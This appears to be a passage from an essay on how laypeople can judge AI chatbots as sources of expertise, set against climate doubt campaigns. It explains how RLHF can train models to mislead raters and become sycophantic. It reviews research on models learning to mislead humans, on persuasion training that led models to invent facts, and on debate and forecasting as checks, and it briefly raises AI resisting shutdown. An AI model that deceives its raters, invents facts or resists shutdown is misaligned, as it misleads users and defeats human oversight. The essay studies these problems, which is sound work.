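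High agreement can also be misleading when models do well. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that models reading cancer research agreed with one another more than human experts did. This was partly because the models wrote longer answers, which had more chances to overlap.

Climate scientists can compare satellites with thermometers, which go wrong for different reasons. Language models have mostly learned from similar text, so they can share the same mistakes, and their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. Disagreement between them is still a useful warning that at least one is wrong. Magnus recommends consulting other kinds of source, then asks why anyone who does so would need the chatbot. One answer is that the chatbot can find those sources quickly, though the user still has to open them.

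### How training can produce the signs of expertise

Contrarians who imitate the signs of expertise have to work at it, by recruiting people with doctorates or founding journals. An AI system can acquire such signs through ordinary training, and this is the main difference from the climate case. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system towards answers that human raters prefer. In its standard form it works as follows:

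1. The system writes two answers to the same question, and a rater chooses the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict raters' choices by giving each answer a score.
3. They adjust the system so that it produces more answers with high scores, while limiting how far it moves from its earlier behaviour.

None of these steps directly measures whether an answer is true. Truth affects the training only if raters can recognise it. If they can't, they have to judge the answer by outward signs, as a layperson judges a human expert.

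Suppose the system is equally likely to give a correct but cautious answer or a wrong but confident one. Raters who can find the error choose the correct answer. Of the others, 80 percent choose the confident one. In the usual mathematical model of RLHF, the difference between the two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Training multiplies the system's odds of giving that answer by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in scores and β controls how strongly the system holds to its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1, the results are:

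| Raters who can find the error | Comparisons that the wrong answer wins | Chance of the wrong answer after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 2% |
| 40% | 48% | 31% |
| 30% | 56% | 92% |

These invented numbers show how training can turn a small bias among raters into a large one in the system. Training almost eliminates the error if half the raters can check the answers, but makes it the normal response if only 30 percent can. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a similar process, in which biased comparisons lead to a biased reward, which then shapes the system's behaviour. It notes that earlier evidence for this process was mostly observational.

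Raters seem to rely on outward signs. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that quotations were the best predictor of which answers people chose, but only a weak sign that an answer was correct. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people assessing chatbots rewarded long answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible.

Training of this kind can make a good sign nearly useless. If quotations appear in 80 percent of correct answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, seeing them doubles the odds that an answer is correct. If training then raises the figures to 98 and 96 percent, seeing a quotation raises the odds by only about 2 percent. Goldman's test for a second expert also applies to such signs, and this one now nearly fails it because it appears almost as often in wrong answers as in correct ones.

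#### What experiments have found

In an early experiment reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had between 3 and 10 minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a story, or its computer programs. RLHF made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. Their rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent for the story questions and 18.3 percent for the programs.

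Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and challenged the result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The experiment had cut the stories so short that in roughly 86 to 88 percent of cases the model couldn't have found the answer. The reward model had no access to the story, so it could reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and used a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent.

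Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the original settings and did not repeat the tests on people. The original study's lead author told them that human judges in earlier work had also seen only part of the story. They still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their result suggests that the incentive matters most when whoever gives the reward can't check the answer. This is uncertain, because when they shortened the text again, the newer model learned little but did not become less accurate.

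Yang and colleagues questioned whether preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They ran three tests on three small open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, developers had trained the models to imitate selected example answers. After that earlier stage, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 percent of what it would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

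This is good evidence that sycophancy can begin earlier than many researchers had assumed. Human approval may still play a part, since people may choose the example answers for the same outward signs that raters like. The models were also much smaller than leading commercial ones, and *Are You Sure You're Sure?* criticises the design of one of the three tests. Yang and colleagues also did not test whether the models made wrong answers convincing, which is different from agreeing with a user.

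*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that training a model only to change people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including inventing facts. The researchers reduced the problem by also rewarding how the model persuaded people. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that, in a study of 76,977 people, extra training and better instructions increased persuasiveness far more than making models larger. A model can therefore become more convincing without a similar gain in knowledge.

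### The comparison with doubt campaigns

A doubt campaign and badly designed AI training can both leave laypeople relying on signs of expertise that no longer indicate reliability. The organisers of a campaign intend to mislead, as when someone added an invented volume number to the Oregon Petition's mailing. Developers who use RLHF may sincerely want accurate answers but still reward confident mistakes because their raters could not spot them.

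This makes Anderson's honesty check less useful for AI. Historians found a tobacco executive's memo about selling doubt, but an AI company whose chatbot misleads people may have no such memo. Checking the developer's funding will not reveal the problem either, since the same company can train one system well and another badly.

Sycophancy also differs from a campaign in that it favours whatever the user already thinks, rather than one particular conclusion. A contrarian and a climate scientist who put leading questions to the same chatbot might both come away more confident. In the experiment by Kahan and his colleagues, people judged an expert by whether they liked his conclusion, and a sycophantic system could give each of them an expert who agrees.

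Bad training is in some ways easier to correct than a contrarian campaign. Developers can hire better raters, give them more time, or retrain the system, whereas a campaign's backers don't want to fix it. Researchers can also ask a model the same question a thousand times with small changes, which they couldn't do with a contrarian.

### What philosophers propose

Magnus considers five ways in which people commonly judge online information and concludes that chatbots frustrate all of them:

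- authority fails because a chatbot has no concern for truth;
- a plausible style is no guide, because the model has learned to write like experts without necessarily acquiring their knowledge;
- plausible content can expose ridiculous claims but can't confirm sensible ones;
- checking a chatbot on familiar topics says little about unfamiliar ones;
- asking several chatbots adds little to asking one.

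Magnus advises against trusting a chatbot without a reason that one can explain clearly. His argument about style is the strongest, and the RLHF example shows how training could make the problem worse. His argument about authority is weaker, because people can have good evidence that a thermometer is accurate even though it has no concern for truth. Magnus replies that a chatbot's accuracy changes with the topic, the wording and each update. That makes testing harder, but someone could still test a fixed version on a defined task.

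Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, is more willing to treat some systems as authorities. Some philosophers hold that people should replace their own reasons with an authority's verdict, because mixing in the judgment of someone less reliable lowers accuracy. Lange thinks this is too risky with AI, whose mistakes can be hard to see. He would have users treat its output as one strong reason among others, and hold back from deferring to it in four situations:

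- the question lies outside the area in which others have validated the system;
- evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has relevant evidence that the system probably did not consider.

The last situation is common. For example, a patient may know about a symptom she never typed in. For the others, a layperson would have to get information from someone else, such as where a system has been validated, so Levy's point that the criteria extend existing trust also applies here.

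Two other frameworks come closer to Anderson's list. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) draw on Hardwig and Goldman and ask that AI systems show competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour, which correspond roughly to expertise, openness to correction and honesty. All eight authors work for Google, which sells such systems, but their proposals would place more demands on developers.

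Karnatak and colleagues start from the idea that a good source must be both competent and responsive to the needs of the people who depend on it. They require a system to make its limits clear, let users inspect and challenge its answers, and take users' own knowledge and experience seriously. The first requirement covers sycophancy, because a system should keep stating its limits accurately when a user pushes back. The second requires a system to show which source supports which claim, so a list of references isn't enough. This helps only users who check the sources, and Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1 percent of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to do so.

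Karnatak and colleagues acknowledge that they offer principles but no way to measure them. A developer could satisfy a rater by adding links and cautious phrases that don't make the answers more reliable, so training could also teach AI systems to merely appear to meet these requirements.

### Outside tests and checkable predictions

Unlike a rater in a hurry, outside testers can use questions whose answers specialists have verified, keep those questions secret, and measure separately how often people believe an answer and how often it is right. If people believed a system's answers much more often than the answers were right, that would show the system is more convincing than accurate. Testers can also object to both right and wrong answers and report how often the model changes each kind. This would help users judge how strongly a changed answer suggests that the original was wrong.

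Debate between AI systems may also help. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues recreated Goldman's problem with AI models as the two experts. Two models that had read a story argued for opposite answers to a question about it, and human judges who had not read the story chose between them. The judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without the debate. They could see which quotations came from the story, so the models could not invent evidence undetected. The result is encouraging for questions that a text can settle, but few public disputes come with a complete text and a known answer.

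Predictions provide the most independent test, because a rater's approval can't change the outcome. A system could forecast next month's rainfall or the result of a laboratory experiment, and someone outside the company could keep the forecasts until the result is known. Ten forecasts are too few to reliably distinguish a system that is right 70 percent of the time on even-odds questions from one that is guessing, but a hundred would usually be enough.

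Some evidence suggests that people would use such a record. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI systems persuaded people in 83 percent of conversations, compared with 65 percent for human persuaders. An AI system with a helpful record was more persuasive than one with a mixed record, while a good record made no clear difference for human persuaders. A record can mislead, though, if the developer has since replaced the system or the user asks about a different subject.

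People who disagree about AI's dangers, as Hinton and LeCun do, could also commit to predictions about the next few years, since nobody can wait to see whether AI causes human extinction. They could predict, for example, whether AI systems will resist attempts to shut them down in realistic tests. The two sides would first have to agree on the test, as James Annan and the Russian physicists did when they chose a temperature record for their bet.
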